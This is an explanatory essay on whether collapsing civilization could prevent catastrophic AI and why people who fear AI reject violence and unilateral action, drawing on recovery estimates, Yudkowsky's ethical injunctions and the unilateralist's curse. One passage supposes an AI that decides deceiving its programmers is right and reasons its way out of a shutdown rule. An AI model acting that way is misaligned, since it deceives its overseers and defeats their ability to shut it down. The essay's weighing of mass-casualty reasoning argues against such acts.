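Refusing to add up different people's interests doesn't clearly defeat the claim that destroying civilization would be best. Some philosophers compare complaints one person at a time, so that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But someone whom an AI torments without end has a stronger complaint than someone who dies in a collapse. The low probability of torment weakens that complaint, since each person faces a small chance of torment if civilization continues and a large chance of death if it is destroyed.

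Even somebody who accepts none of this has practical reasons to cooperate. People who care mainly about suffering are a small minority, and others can often give them what they most want while giving up little themselves. Suppose a rule on how AI systems treat digital minds lowers the chance of a worst outcome from 1% to 0.4%, but makes the good future worth 99 instead of 100. For somebody who values the worst outcome at −10,000, the expected value of building AI rises from −50 to 9.5, which is better than extinction. For somebody who values it at only −100, the expected value rises slightly, from 49 to 49.1, so both would vote for the rule. Writers who want to reduce suffering have recommended this kind of work, including calming the race between AI developers and building institutions through which people with different values can compromise. Other people would be unlikely to bargain with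 a movement that was considering destroying everything they valued.

Extinction also can't be undone. Someone who is wrong about $W$, digital consciousness or ethics can correct the mistake during a halt, but not after extinction. This matters even to a convinced negative utilitarian, who might one day learn that creatures elsewhere in the universe are suffering and that only an advanced civilization could help them.

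These practical reasons hold in the actual world, where nobody has a painless weapon and everyone needs other people's help. Smart's ruler needs no help, and we could stipulate that the ruler is certain about everything, so anyone who objects to pressing the button has to appeal to rights or give up the theory.

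## Would the collapse of civilization prevent the worst AI?

A collapse of civilization would probably delay advanced AI without preventing it. Nearly every catastrophe researchers have considered would leave survivors, and their descendants would probably rebuild industry and eventually computers. Billions of deaths might therefore not prevent a worst outcome, which is a problem even for someone who thinks preventing it would justify those deaths.

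*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the length of a collapse from the chance of recovery, since a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. A collapse would have to be permanent to prevent AI for good, and the claim that civilization would never recover is much stronger than the claim that it would fall.

### Would anyone survive?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She considered three hypothetical catastrophes of increasing severity.

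| Killed at first | Initial survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction, in her words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary severe cooling | "Fairly unlikely" |

In the first two cases, she expects many of the initial survivors to die in famines and fights over food. The leftover supplies would keep the rest alive for between a year and a decade, long enough for people who can't farm or fish to learn. She estimates that after the mildest catastrophe, more than 50 million subsistence farmers would still have the skills and resources to feed themselves.

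History offers some evidence against her. The Franklin expedition, a group of more than 100 explorers, died slowly in the Arctic because they didn't know how the local Inuit hunted. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved such expeditions and found almost all of it. (Reading about a technique is easier than using it when you're starving, and she names this as one of her main uncertainties.)

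Her main argument is statistical. Between 100 and 1,000 people, with enough of each sex, could repopulate the Earth. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

$$0.99^{800}\approx0.0003,$$

or about one in 3,000. Put the same people into 80 groups of 100,000 and it rises to 45%. So the result depends heavily on how many groups there are and whether one disaster could hit many of them at once. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain.

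She spent no more than a few hours on most of these questions and calls her analysis a first step. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* gives similar reasons for expecting people to survive, but warns that these reasons could all be mistaken because there has been so little research.

Climate and crop simulations published in 2022 support the view that a nuclear war would kill most people but not everyone. In the worst scenario, in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, smoke would block so much sunlight that harvests would fall by about 90% within four years. If countries stopped trading food, more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the simulation would starve by the end of the second year, leaving roughly a billion, close to Rodriguez's second case. Australia would still grow enough wheat to feed its people, and New Zealand would also do better than most countries.

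These figures are very uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, found that each step from the first explosion to the effect on society adds uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how much smoke the fires would produce, how ecosystems would respond to sudden cooling or how people would behave. The committee ran no simulations of its own and judged the existing modelling insufficient. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. But even if a real famine killed 99% of the people who survive in the simulation, about 10 million would be left, well above the range where Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes likely.

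### Would the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez tried to answer this question too, in a rough draft from 2019 and 2020. She posted it more than two years later and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She assumed the worst plausible case, in which people go back to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly once the climate is suitable.

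Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess for the time from farming to industry was 10,000 years, or 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

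She then estimated how much faster or slower the survivors would be than the people who did it the first time.

| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
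| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a speed-up of about 2.7 times, and multiplying the highest gives 90 times. This shortens the 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700 years, and the 90,000 to between 1,000 and 33,000.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls her estimate of that part very speculative. Without that part, her best guess would be between about 1,100 and 18,000 years. But the longer time has little effect on whether people eventually recover, because natural extinction is so rare. Assuming a yearly extinction risk of one in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, she put the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. With a risk of one in 14,000, an upper limit based only on the history of our own species, the chance could be as low as 32%.

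All of these percentages assume that only natural extinction can stop a recovery, which leaves out permanent stagnation and further disasters caused by people. Rodriguez later became more pessimistic, mainly because global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. *How long until recovery after collapse*, a review of the research, found no papers specifically on the step from pre-industrial to industrial society. A 90% chance of recovery is therefore a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out 60%.

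#### Depleted resources

Depleted resources are the most common reason for thinking that a collapse could be permanent. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels, so a new civilization couldn't industrialize the way ours did. The post leaves open whether charcoal could feasibly replace coal.

Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains for at least one more attempt to rebuild. In 2018 a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850, and reaching that coal doesn't require very advanced technology. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities instead of smelting ore. She is much less sure that people could rebuild many times.

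*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* explores the worry that each civilization uses up resources, making each recovery harder than the last. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates several imaginary futures over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. Civilization never collapses in two of them, but in another it collapses nearly ten times on average. These results depend on each scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Even repeated collapses wouldn't reliably prevent advanced AI if civilization kept recovering, because it would need to develop it only once.

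#### Refusing to rebuild

Survivors might also reject advanced technology, though Rodriguez doubts this would last. Every group would have to keep refusing it for thousands of years, even though any group that gave in would quickly benefit. Forcing them all to comply would take weapons and surveillance on a worldwide scale, which a collapsed society wouldn't have. A permanent ban on AI would therefore be harder to enforce after a collapse than it is today, when governments can at least count chips and inspect data centres.

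### Who would build AI the second time?

A collapse that survivors recover from helps only if they then build AI more safely than people would today. Brian Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that they might well build it less safely. He thinks recovery is likely and cites several researchers who agree. Robin Hanson, for example, expects humanity to return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years.

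Tomasik argues that catastrophes make war more likely, and that war makes governments develop technology quickly, take risks to get it first and distrust each other. His main example is the atomic bomb. The United States employed more than 130,000 people to build it during the Second World War, and most of the countries that built one later were also in conflict with a rival. Governments that raced for AGI in the same way would use whatever design worked first and have little time to agree on protections for powerless minds, such as the suffering workers that an indifferent AI might build. Tomasik guesses that a future that begins with such a race could be 10% to 1,000% worse, in expectation, than one that begins with slow, cooperative development.

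This applies best to a catastrophe that leaves some governments standing. After a total collapse, there would be nobody to race for a long time, and the wars of the first generation might be forgotten by the time anyone could build a computer. For that case, Tomasik argues that today's world is unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards, so a collapse would be "a roll of the dice" that could easily produce something worse. He also thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because societies in conflict have to improve their technology but don't have to treat people well. A rebuilt civilization might be a technologically advanced dictatorship, which could put an obedient AI in the hands of a cruel ruler.

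A collapse might also wipe out alignment research. Rodriguez points out that small populations tend to lose skills that people learn from each other, because few pupils surpass their teachers. Survivors could relearn farming and basic physics from books, but alignment research is new, few people do it, and the large AI models they experiment on would no longer exist. The next civilization might have to restart alignment research as well as AI development.

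Tomasik is less sure that his conclusion holds for negative utilitarians, for whom the spread of civilization into space may be the main danger. In 2015 he added a note saying he was now less hopeful that preventing catastrophes was good on that view, because some catastrophes were more likely to cause complete extinction than he had thought. He no longer supported work to reduce extinction risks other than those from AGI. But he says people should never support catastrophes, even if they would improve the far future, because too many others care about preventing them and there are better ways to improve the future that everyone can accept.

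#### *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*

A half-joking online post, *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, gives five reasons against deliberately seeking a collapse.

1. It could go wrong. It might kill everybody, or leave only remote tribes who had no part in recent moral progress. It might also be too mild, and make some governments angrier and more desperate to build AI weapons.
2. The institutions that survive could be worse than today's, and institutions are hard to change.
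3. A failed attempt would ruin the reputation of the people behind it and undo much of the good work of their movement.
4. Birth rates have fallen because attitudes have changed, so the survivors might not have enough children to rebuild.
5. People should avoid causing extreme suffering if they can stop misaligned AI some other way.

The second reason is the strongest one about safety, and it supports Tomasik. The fourth is an odd argument against collapse, since someone who wants to prevent AI would be glad if nobody rebuilt. The fifth requires only a small chance that there is another way.

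The post concludes that seeking a collapse is "probably (60%)" a bad idea. One commenter thought 60% was far too low and guessed that only about five in 1,000 such worlds would turn out well. The author replied that the 60% was imprecise, but disputed the commenter's figure for worlds where the collapse has already happened and people can rebuild.

#### Might survivors be more careful?

There is a reasonable case that the survivors of a collapse would be wiser by the time they could build AI. The post argues that moral progress is more likely than technology to survive a collapse, because it doesn't need factories or global trade. Rodriguez's draft gives this some support, since many religious and political traditions have outlasted the tools of the people who founded them. If people lost their technology but kept their values, they'd have centuries to improve on those values before AI was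 possible again. They might also remember that powerful technology can end a civilization. Tomasik notes that the First World War turned many artists from utopias to dystopias, and that people who have suffered badly often care more about the suffering of others.

But traditions that last for thousands of years include tribal loyalty and belief in eternal punishment as well as kindness. The lesson survivors drew would also depend on what had caused the collapse. They might fear AI if it had caused the collapse, but if people had destroyed civilization to stop AI, survivors might remember AI's opponents as mass murderers and distrust anyone who urged caution.

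Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a rebuilt civilization would have to be fairly peaceful to colonize space. Tomasik answered that it could keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty among its members that didn't extend to outsiders. Neither would help minds that nobody regarded as members.

### What a collapse is worth

In the example with invented numbers, building AI now is worth −50 when the worst outcome is valued at −10,000. Suppose the survivors of a collapse have a 90% chance of recovering, and their attempt at AI is exactly as risky as building it now. If they never recover, the value is 0. The collapse is then worth

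$$0.9\times(-50)+0.1\times0=-45,$$

before counting the deaths. That is barely better than building now and far worse than a peaceful delay (+10) or a lasting halt (+20). Giving the survivors' lives some value makes little difference. If a permanently pre-industrial world were worth as much as a lasting halt, the collapse would be worth −43.

Even a halt that fails 90% of the time does better than collapse, since it is also worth −43 without requiring anyone to die. A halt needs only about a 7% chance of lasting to match the collapse at −45. So somebody who favours collapse because treaties are unreliable has to believe that treaties almost never work.

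The next table shows how the value of a collapse changes with the chance of recovery and the safety of the survivors' attempt.

| The survivors' attempt | 90% chance of recovery | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous than building now (50% good future, 1.5% worst outcome) | −90 | −50 | −10 |
| As dangerous as building now (50% and 1%) | −45 | −25 | −5 |
| As safe as building after a delay (60% and 0.5%) | 9 | 5 | 1 |
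| Much safer (70% and 0.3%) | 36 | 20 | 4 |

The two arguments for collapse depend on opposite assumptions about recovery. The first is that collapse prevents AI, which is strongest if recovery is unlikely, but even a permanent collapse scores 0, below the delay. The second is that collapse gives people a second chance, which is strongest if recovery is likely. It also requires survivors to be much more careful than people today would be even after a delay. In the bottom row, a collapse scores higher than the delay if the chance of recovery is above 25%, and higher than the lasting halt if it is above 50%. Nobody has shown that survivors would be anywhere near that careful.

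*Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* states the second argument more formally in a comment by its author. Let $a$ be the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, $b$ the chance that people never recover from a collapse, and $c$ the chance that a later society would be better organized to handle the danger. The argument is that if $a$ is greater than $b$ and $c$ is greater than 0.5, collapse seems desirable to someone who cares mainly about the far future.

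This doesn't follow, because $c$ measures how *likely* the later society is to be better and not *how much* better it would be. Suppose $a$ is 20%, $b$ is 10% and $c$ is 60%. Without a collapse, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through. Now suppose the better society would face a risk of 15% and the worse one a risk of 25%, which averages 19%. With a collapse, humanity's chance is

$$0.9\times0.81=0.73,$$

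which is lower, even though both conditions hold. To do better than 80%, the later society's average risk would have to be below about 11%, little more than half of today's.

If no delay or halt is possible, the choice is between building now at −50 and a collapse at −45. Collapse loses its 5-point advantage if the survivors' attempt has a 1.06% chance of a worst outcome instead of 1%, and a single dictatorship or arms race could easily raise the chance that much. The advantage also has to outweigh the deaths. It equals a quarter of the value that the example gives to humanity living on without advanced AI, and most people would think that killing billions of people is a greater loss. Somebody who cares only about suffering might not count the lost lives, but would still have to count the suffering from famine.

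## Why do people who accept the danger reject violence and acting alone?

Most people who accept the danger reject violence because they think killing is wrong and expect violence to make the danger worse. Many also distrust anyone, themselves included, who decides alone that saving the world requires a crime.

### The charge of insincerity

Critics have often argued that anyone who really believed AI might destroy humanity would use violence to stop it. In 2011, one critic explained in an online forum why they wouldn't donate to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. If the Institute believed its own warnings, the critic wrote, it would lobby against careless AI projects and have dangerous researchers killed. It did neither, so the critic couldn't take it seriously. Others have since made the same argument using expected value. They say that if doom is nearly certain, anything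 that slows it is worth doing, so people who won't even discuss violence can't believe their own warnings.

Like the case for destroying civilization, the charge assumes that nothing peaceful would work better and that a good enough result makes killing permissible. It also assumes that violence would reduce the danger. Someone can be terrified of AI and reject all three assumptions.

The critic soon backed down, said the part about killing wasn't serious, and proposed tracking AI projects and lobbying to defund the dangerous ones instead. Other forum members had pointed out that the motive for such a killing would be obvious, so suspicion would fall on everyone who had ever publicly worried about Unfriendly AI. They also thought the critic had misunderstood AI researchers, who would die along with everyone else and so have a selfish reason to listen. The critic reasonably replied that they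 had once worked for a company whose medical software raised child mortality, and the programmers joked about it. But if companies can't be trusted to listen, that is a reason to regulate them, which the critic had also suggested.

A few months earlier, *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk* (2011) had raised the same issue. The title refers to the heroine of the *Terminator* films, who at one point tries to kill an engineer before his work can lead to a murderous AI. The poster argued that an uncaring AI is easier to build than a Friendly one, so careless developers will probably finish first. The only solution the poster could see was "morally abhorrent", and they wanted help finding a better one. (They later removed the details.)

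The answer other participants praised most, apparently by Carl Shulman, was that such crimes would almost certainly worsen humanity's prospects "in the name of an unlikely and limited gain". Thought experiments hide this because people have to suppose that an act with terrible consequences will have good ones. The answer's author was worried that the discussion might encourage "mentally unstable people who don't think things through", not that it would persuade careful people. Another participant said that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already reported at least two death threats from people who had read the Institute's arguments.

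Someone else pointed out that a group known to abandon its ethics when it thinks the world is at stake can't keep allies, because nobody will trust it at those times. People who fear outcomes worse than extinction always think the world is at stake. If they had this reputation, any treaty or compromise they offered would be worth very little, since everyone would expect them to break it as soon as they thought that would be better.

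One participant compared AI with asteroids. A large asteroid will eventually hit the Earth unless somebody deflects it, and people who oppose paying for asteroid defence are in a sense helping to cause the impact. But hardly anyone would conclude that it's permissible to kill them.

The main dissenter in the thread objected to a line of Yudkowsky's that another participant had quoted, "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet." The dissenter imagined an orator in a slave society who is winning support for atrocities, and thought killing him would be right. This is a reasonable objection to a rule with no exceptions. But on AI, the dissenter said they weren't qualified to decide on drastic measures themselves and would at most alert the authorities. They expected a state agency to act if force against an AI project were ever needed. Someone replied that state agencies also consist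 of fallible people, and that one person's decision had prevented nuclear war at least once, and perhaps twice, during the Cold War.

### Rules to keep when breaking them seems right

Yudkowsky had argued generally against this sort of reasoning in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). An ethical injunction is a rule that a person keeps even when breaking it seems right. One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, "even if it's the right thing to do". His reason is that people who conclude that such a murder is right are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception.

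Yudkowsky says that humans run on "corrupted hardware". When somebody decides that they must rob a bank for the greater good, the most likely explanation is that something has corrupted their judgment. Some kinds of act, such as deceiving oneself, have also occasionally gone disastrously wrong for reasons nobody had considered, and people can't include reasons they haven't thought of in their calculations.

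An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose one person in 100,000 ever faces a situation in which killing somebody really would save the world, and always recognizes it. Suppose one in 1,000 becomes convinced of this by mistake. Among 100,000 people, one is right and about 100 are wrong, so anybody who is convinced has roughly a 1% chance of being right. Feeling very sure raises that chance only if the mistaken people feel less sure, but fanatics usually feel at least as sure.

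Somebody who maximizes expected value might answer that a 1% chance is plenty when the alternative is a worst outcome. But mistaken violence can also make a worst outcome more likely, for instance by destroying the trust that a treaty needs. Suppose an attack lowers the risk of a worst outcome by one percentage point if the attacker is right and raises it by a tenth of a point if the attacker is wrong. The average change in risk, in percentage points, is

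$$0.01\times(-1)+0.99\times0.1\approx+0.09.$$

An attack makes the worst outcome more likely on average. If that outcome is a thousand times as bad as the attacker thought, the attack is a thousand times as harmful. So the greater harm doesn't strengthen the argument for violence unless the attacker also has good reason to think the violence would work.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't replace ethical injunctions by including their own unreliability in the calculation and then doing whatever comes out best, because reasoning about one's own errors can be corrupted too. He compares this to an AI under development whose programmers give it a rule to shut down if it ever decides that deceiving them is right. The shutdown has to be automatic because an AI with faulty goals is the kind that would decide this, and if it could reconsider the rule, it would probably find a reason to stay on.

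Yudkowsky doesn't claim that injunctions hold in every conceivable situation. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear programme. A watchman found them on board but agreed to overlook it when they said they were escaping the Gestapo, and they decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but says he "can't say a word against it". But it's hard to use this example to defend private violence, because the saboteurs were fighting for one side in a declared war and didn't rely only on their own judgment.

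### The unilateralist's curse

The problem is worse when many people can act separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good.

Suppose that 10 groups want to prevent a worst outcome and each could carry out an act that would in fact be harmful. Each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

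$$1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40.$$

If each of 50 groups independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. None of them has to be malicious or unusually careless, and the restraint of the groups that judge correctly does nothing to stop one that gets it wrong.

The same thing happens when agents estimate how good an act would be. Suppose its true value is −1 and each agent's estimate is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has a 16% chance of thinking the act is worthwhile. With 10 agents, the chance that at least one thinks so is 82%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains the related "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

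Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone. Agents could share their evidence before deciding, treat the fact that nobody else has acted as evidence against acting, or leave the decision to a vote or a legal authority. A vote helps most in the example. To get the combined risk back down to 5% without one, each of the 10 groups would have to cut its own error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. If at least six groups had to agree, the chance of a wrong decision would be about three in a million. (The real figure would be higher, because people who read the same websites tend to make the same mistakes.)

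*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and Bostrom and his colleagues concede this. Plenty of good has come from people who acted without permission. Bill Joy's plan for relinquishing dangerous technologies depended on scientists willing to make great personal sacrifices to blow the whistle. This is a good objection to telling everyone to conform all the time, but a much weaker defence of killing people, because others can check a whistleblower's claims and correct mistakes, while a killing can't be undone.

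The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies too. If 10 companies could each build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one built a dangerous one. This is a strong argument for rules that bind all of them. It also counts against violence, because an opponent of AI who says that no company may risk everybody's lives on its own judgment can hardly claim the right to do the same.

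### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay in their offices because of a threat from someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In spring 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Dee's *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, banned the suspect and said he had never been a formal member. One forum commenter had heard that both PauseAI and Stop AI had already rejected the suspect's open interest in violence.

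Dee, who writes about internet culture, mentions the Altman case alongside one closer to the fear of outcomes worse than extinction. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. He objected to bringing people into existence without their consent, a view related to efilism, which holds that life involves so much suffering that it should end. Online efilist forums condemned the bombing. His motive had nothing to do with AI, but the case shows that the worry in the 2011 thread about unstable readers wasn't far-fetched. Dee thinks people who commit such acts tend to pick up these ideas second-hand and aren't the ones who attend a movement's events, though she admits she may be naive.

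Some critics blamed the people who had warned about AI. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's 2023 line about destroying a rogue data centre was violent rhetoric that had helped create this moment. Shapira answered that people who share his fears do act as though the danger is urgent, but that he had never called for lawless violence.

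Yudkowsky thinks the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to stay peaceful, but can't be expected to succeed with every disturbed person in the population. He argues that if leaders had to keep quiet in case one such person reacted badly, nobody could warn about any serious danger. He is right that people may give such warnings, but this doesn't settle how they should phrase them. Anyone who tells a large audience that everybody is about to die has good reason to also explain why violence wouldn't help. When others wanted to delete the 2011 thread, a participant similarly objected that this would also bury the best arguments against violence, and that somebody who had never seen them might get hurt or hurt others.

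### Why stopping one company isn't enough

Yudkowsky made his fullest argument against violence after the attack on Altman's house, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He begins with people who reason that AI can't really be capable of killing everyone, because if it were, terrible acts might be justified. This is a fallacy, since whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how such systems work and whether people can control them, not on what someone might use the answer to justify.

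He then argues that the supposed justification fails anyway, because attacks on individual people or companies wouldn't save anybody. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it down, he says, Google would replace him. If Google gave up on AI altogether, its researchers would go elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. No single researcher's idea is essential either, because somebody else would find a different one that worked a few months later.

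Yudkowsky writes that shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In many other campaigns, partial success brings a roughly proportional benefit. Preventing one coal-fired power station, for example, means a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Yudkowsky compares a desperate person who turns to violence with a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

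Several readers thought the comparison was unfair, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence on AI. One suggested a better comparison would be someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. That person has at least identified something they associate with the disease, but has badly misjudged how much of it the bombing would prevent.

Another reader objected that closing Google's AI lab might gain months, which people could use to pass laws or improve alignment. Yudkowsky does overstate his case, because months can be valuable. If they weren't, there would be little point in a short delay. But this reader was defending lawful local efforts, which can also bring in new supporters and spread from one state or country to the next. Another reader replied that some local efforts help build a coalition with the power to act globally, while others, including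 political violence, make that harder.

A few commenters suggested that fear might change the incentives of AI companies, or at least draw attention to the cause. Someone replied that attacks would probably weaken the safety teams inside those companies and make an international treaty less likely. If so, violence undermines the policy that could stop everyone, in return for a small chance of briefly slowing one company. It could also make the worst outcomes more likely, because developers who fear for their lives have reason to work in secret or under military protection, where outsiders can't check what goals they are giving an AI or whom it will obey.

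Yudkowsky points to the people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They expected their families to burn if every country got the bomb, but they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines, and nobody takes that as a sign that they were insincere. Such attacks wouldn't have removed any government's reason for wanting nuclear weapons, so these people worked on an international system to limit the spread of the weapons. Yudkowsky also warns young readers about opponents who taunt them for not being violent. Opponents who expected violence to hurt AI companies would be afraid of provoking it, so the taunts suggest that they expect it to hurt the companies' critics.

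The essay's focus on what works made some readers uneasy because it seemed to leave open that terrorism would be fine if it were effective. When asked about this, Yudkowsky said that wasn't his view and pointed to his long-held position on ends and means. Other people who worry about AI said plainly that trying to murder Altman is evil, but added that this may not persuade somebody who is considering terrorism. One reader suggested that the moral and practical objections might be connected, because people need to be able to trust each other, especially when they think the world may be ending.

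### Law also depends on force

Enforcing a treaty can kill people too. In 2023 Yudkowsky acknowledged that it might mean sanctions that starve families, or a war, and he thought threatening these wasn't morally very different from doing them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he says he would have the United States and China warn North Korea that they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even though North Korea may have about 50 nuclear bombs. A war that began this way could kill far more people than any private attacker.

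He replies that lawful force, when it works properly, is predictable and avoidable. A bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but people can learn the rules of a few authorities and avoid force by following them. They can't do that with an unknown number of strangers who each decide for themselves who deserves to die. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, and wants the law to forbid everyone, including Altman, from building a superintelligence. He also favours stating threats clearly in advance, since wars have started because a government didn't realize what would provoke one.

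But the people who can avoid the force may not be the ones who suffer it. A dictator can avoid an airstrike or sanctions by closing a data centre, but the cleaners who work there at night and the children who would go hungry can't. So predictability alone doesn't justify force on this scale. Its defenders also have to show that the treaty has a real chance of working and that gentler measures wouldn't be enough, and private violence fails to meet those same conditions.

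Other readers doubted that state force is always predictable. One who lives in Russia said its laws are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, so the government can punish anyone it likes. Another cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament claimed to be defending rules that the king was violating. Yudkowsky limits his claim to states that function well, so his defence of a treaty applies only if its enforcers can't use it as an excuse to arrest or bomb anyone they want.

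One critic agreed with Yudkowsky that private violence is wrong and foolish, but thought a treaty would also fail because dictatorships would break it in secret. People who use torture might then control an AI, which the critic considered much worse than a quick death. This is a serious objection to a badly enforced treaty and an even stronger one to attacks on companies, because attackers could most easily reach people who live openly in free countries, while a dictatorship's secret projects would continue.

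### Does violence work for political movements?

Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements to be more successful, but he cites none, and several readers asked for them. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), by the political scientist Max Abrahms, contains some. Abrahms listed the 42 policy goals of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, and found that the groups had achieved three of them, or 7%. All three successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked military targets, and none to groups that mostly attacked civilians.

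Abrahms attributes this to how the victims interpret an attack. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated goals, and sees no point in making concessions. A movement that says it wants to save everybody's life would find it especially hard to explain why it began by killing people.

His sample may have missed some successes, because a group that won and disbanded before 2001 couldn't be on the State Department's list. Many of the groups also had extremely ambitious goals, such as destroying a state, which might have failed by any method. A RAND study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki (2008) avoids the first problem by covering 648 groups active at some time between 1968 and 2006. Of the groups that had ended, about 10% ended because they won. That is still a low success rate, though it doesn't show how the same groups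 would have done if they had been peaceful.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is participation. Many more people can join a strike or a march than an armed group, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd that includes people like their own families.

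Later researchers have questioned how much of that gap is due to nonviolence. Organizers may choose peaceful methods when they already expect to win, and governments may crush some peaceful movements before they grow large enough to be counted. Many campaigns classified as nonviolent had riots on their fringes. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, was associated with steps towards democracy. Chenoweth has also reported that both kinds of campaign have become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones have succeeded.

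A campaign against AI in a democracy is more like the Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 than a revolution, because those protesters also needed to win over voters. Omar Wasow studied these protests and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent ones. To separate the effect of violent protests from other causes, he used rainfall, which keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violence in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

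One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed the research on protests and thought the attack on Altman's house resembled a protest more than an uprising. The commenter was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Others thought even this was too confident. They suspected that journals would be reluctant to publish a paper in favour of violence, and that successful violent movements later hide or excuse their violence. One pointed out that former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, now have good university jobs. Somebody replied that the members' later careers don't show whether the bombings advanced their cause.

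There is less evidence on whether a violent fringe helps or harms an otherwise peaceful movement. The fringe might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. The commenter who reviewed the research guessed that a purely peaceful movement would do best, but knew of no good study that tested this directly.
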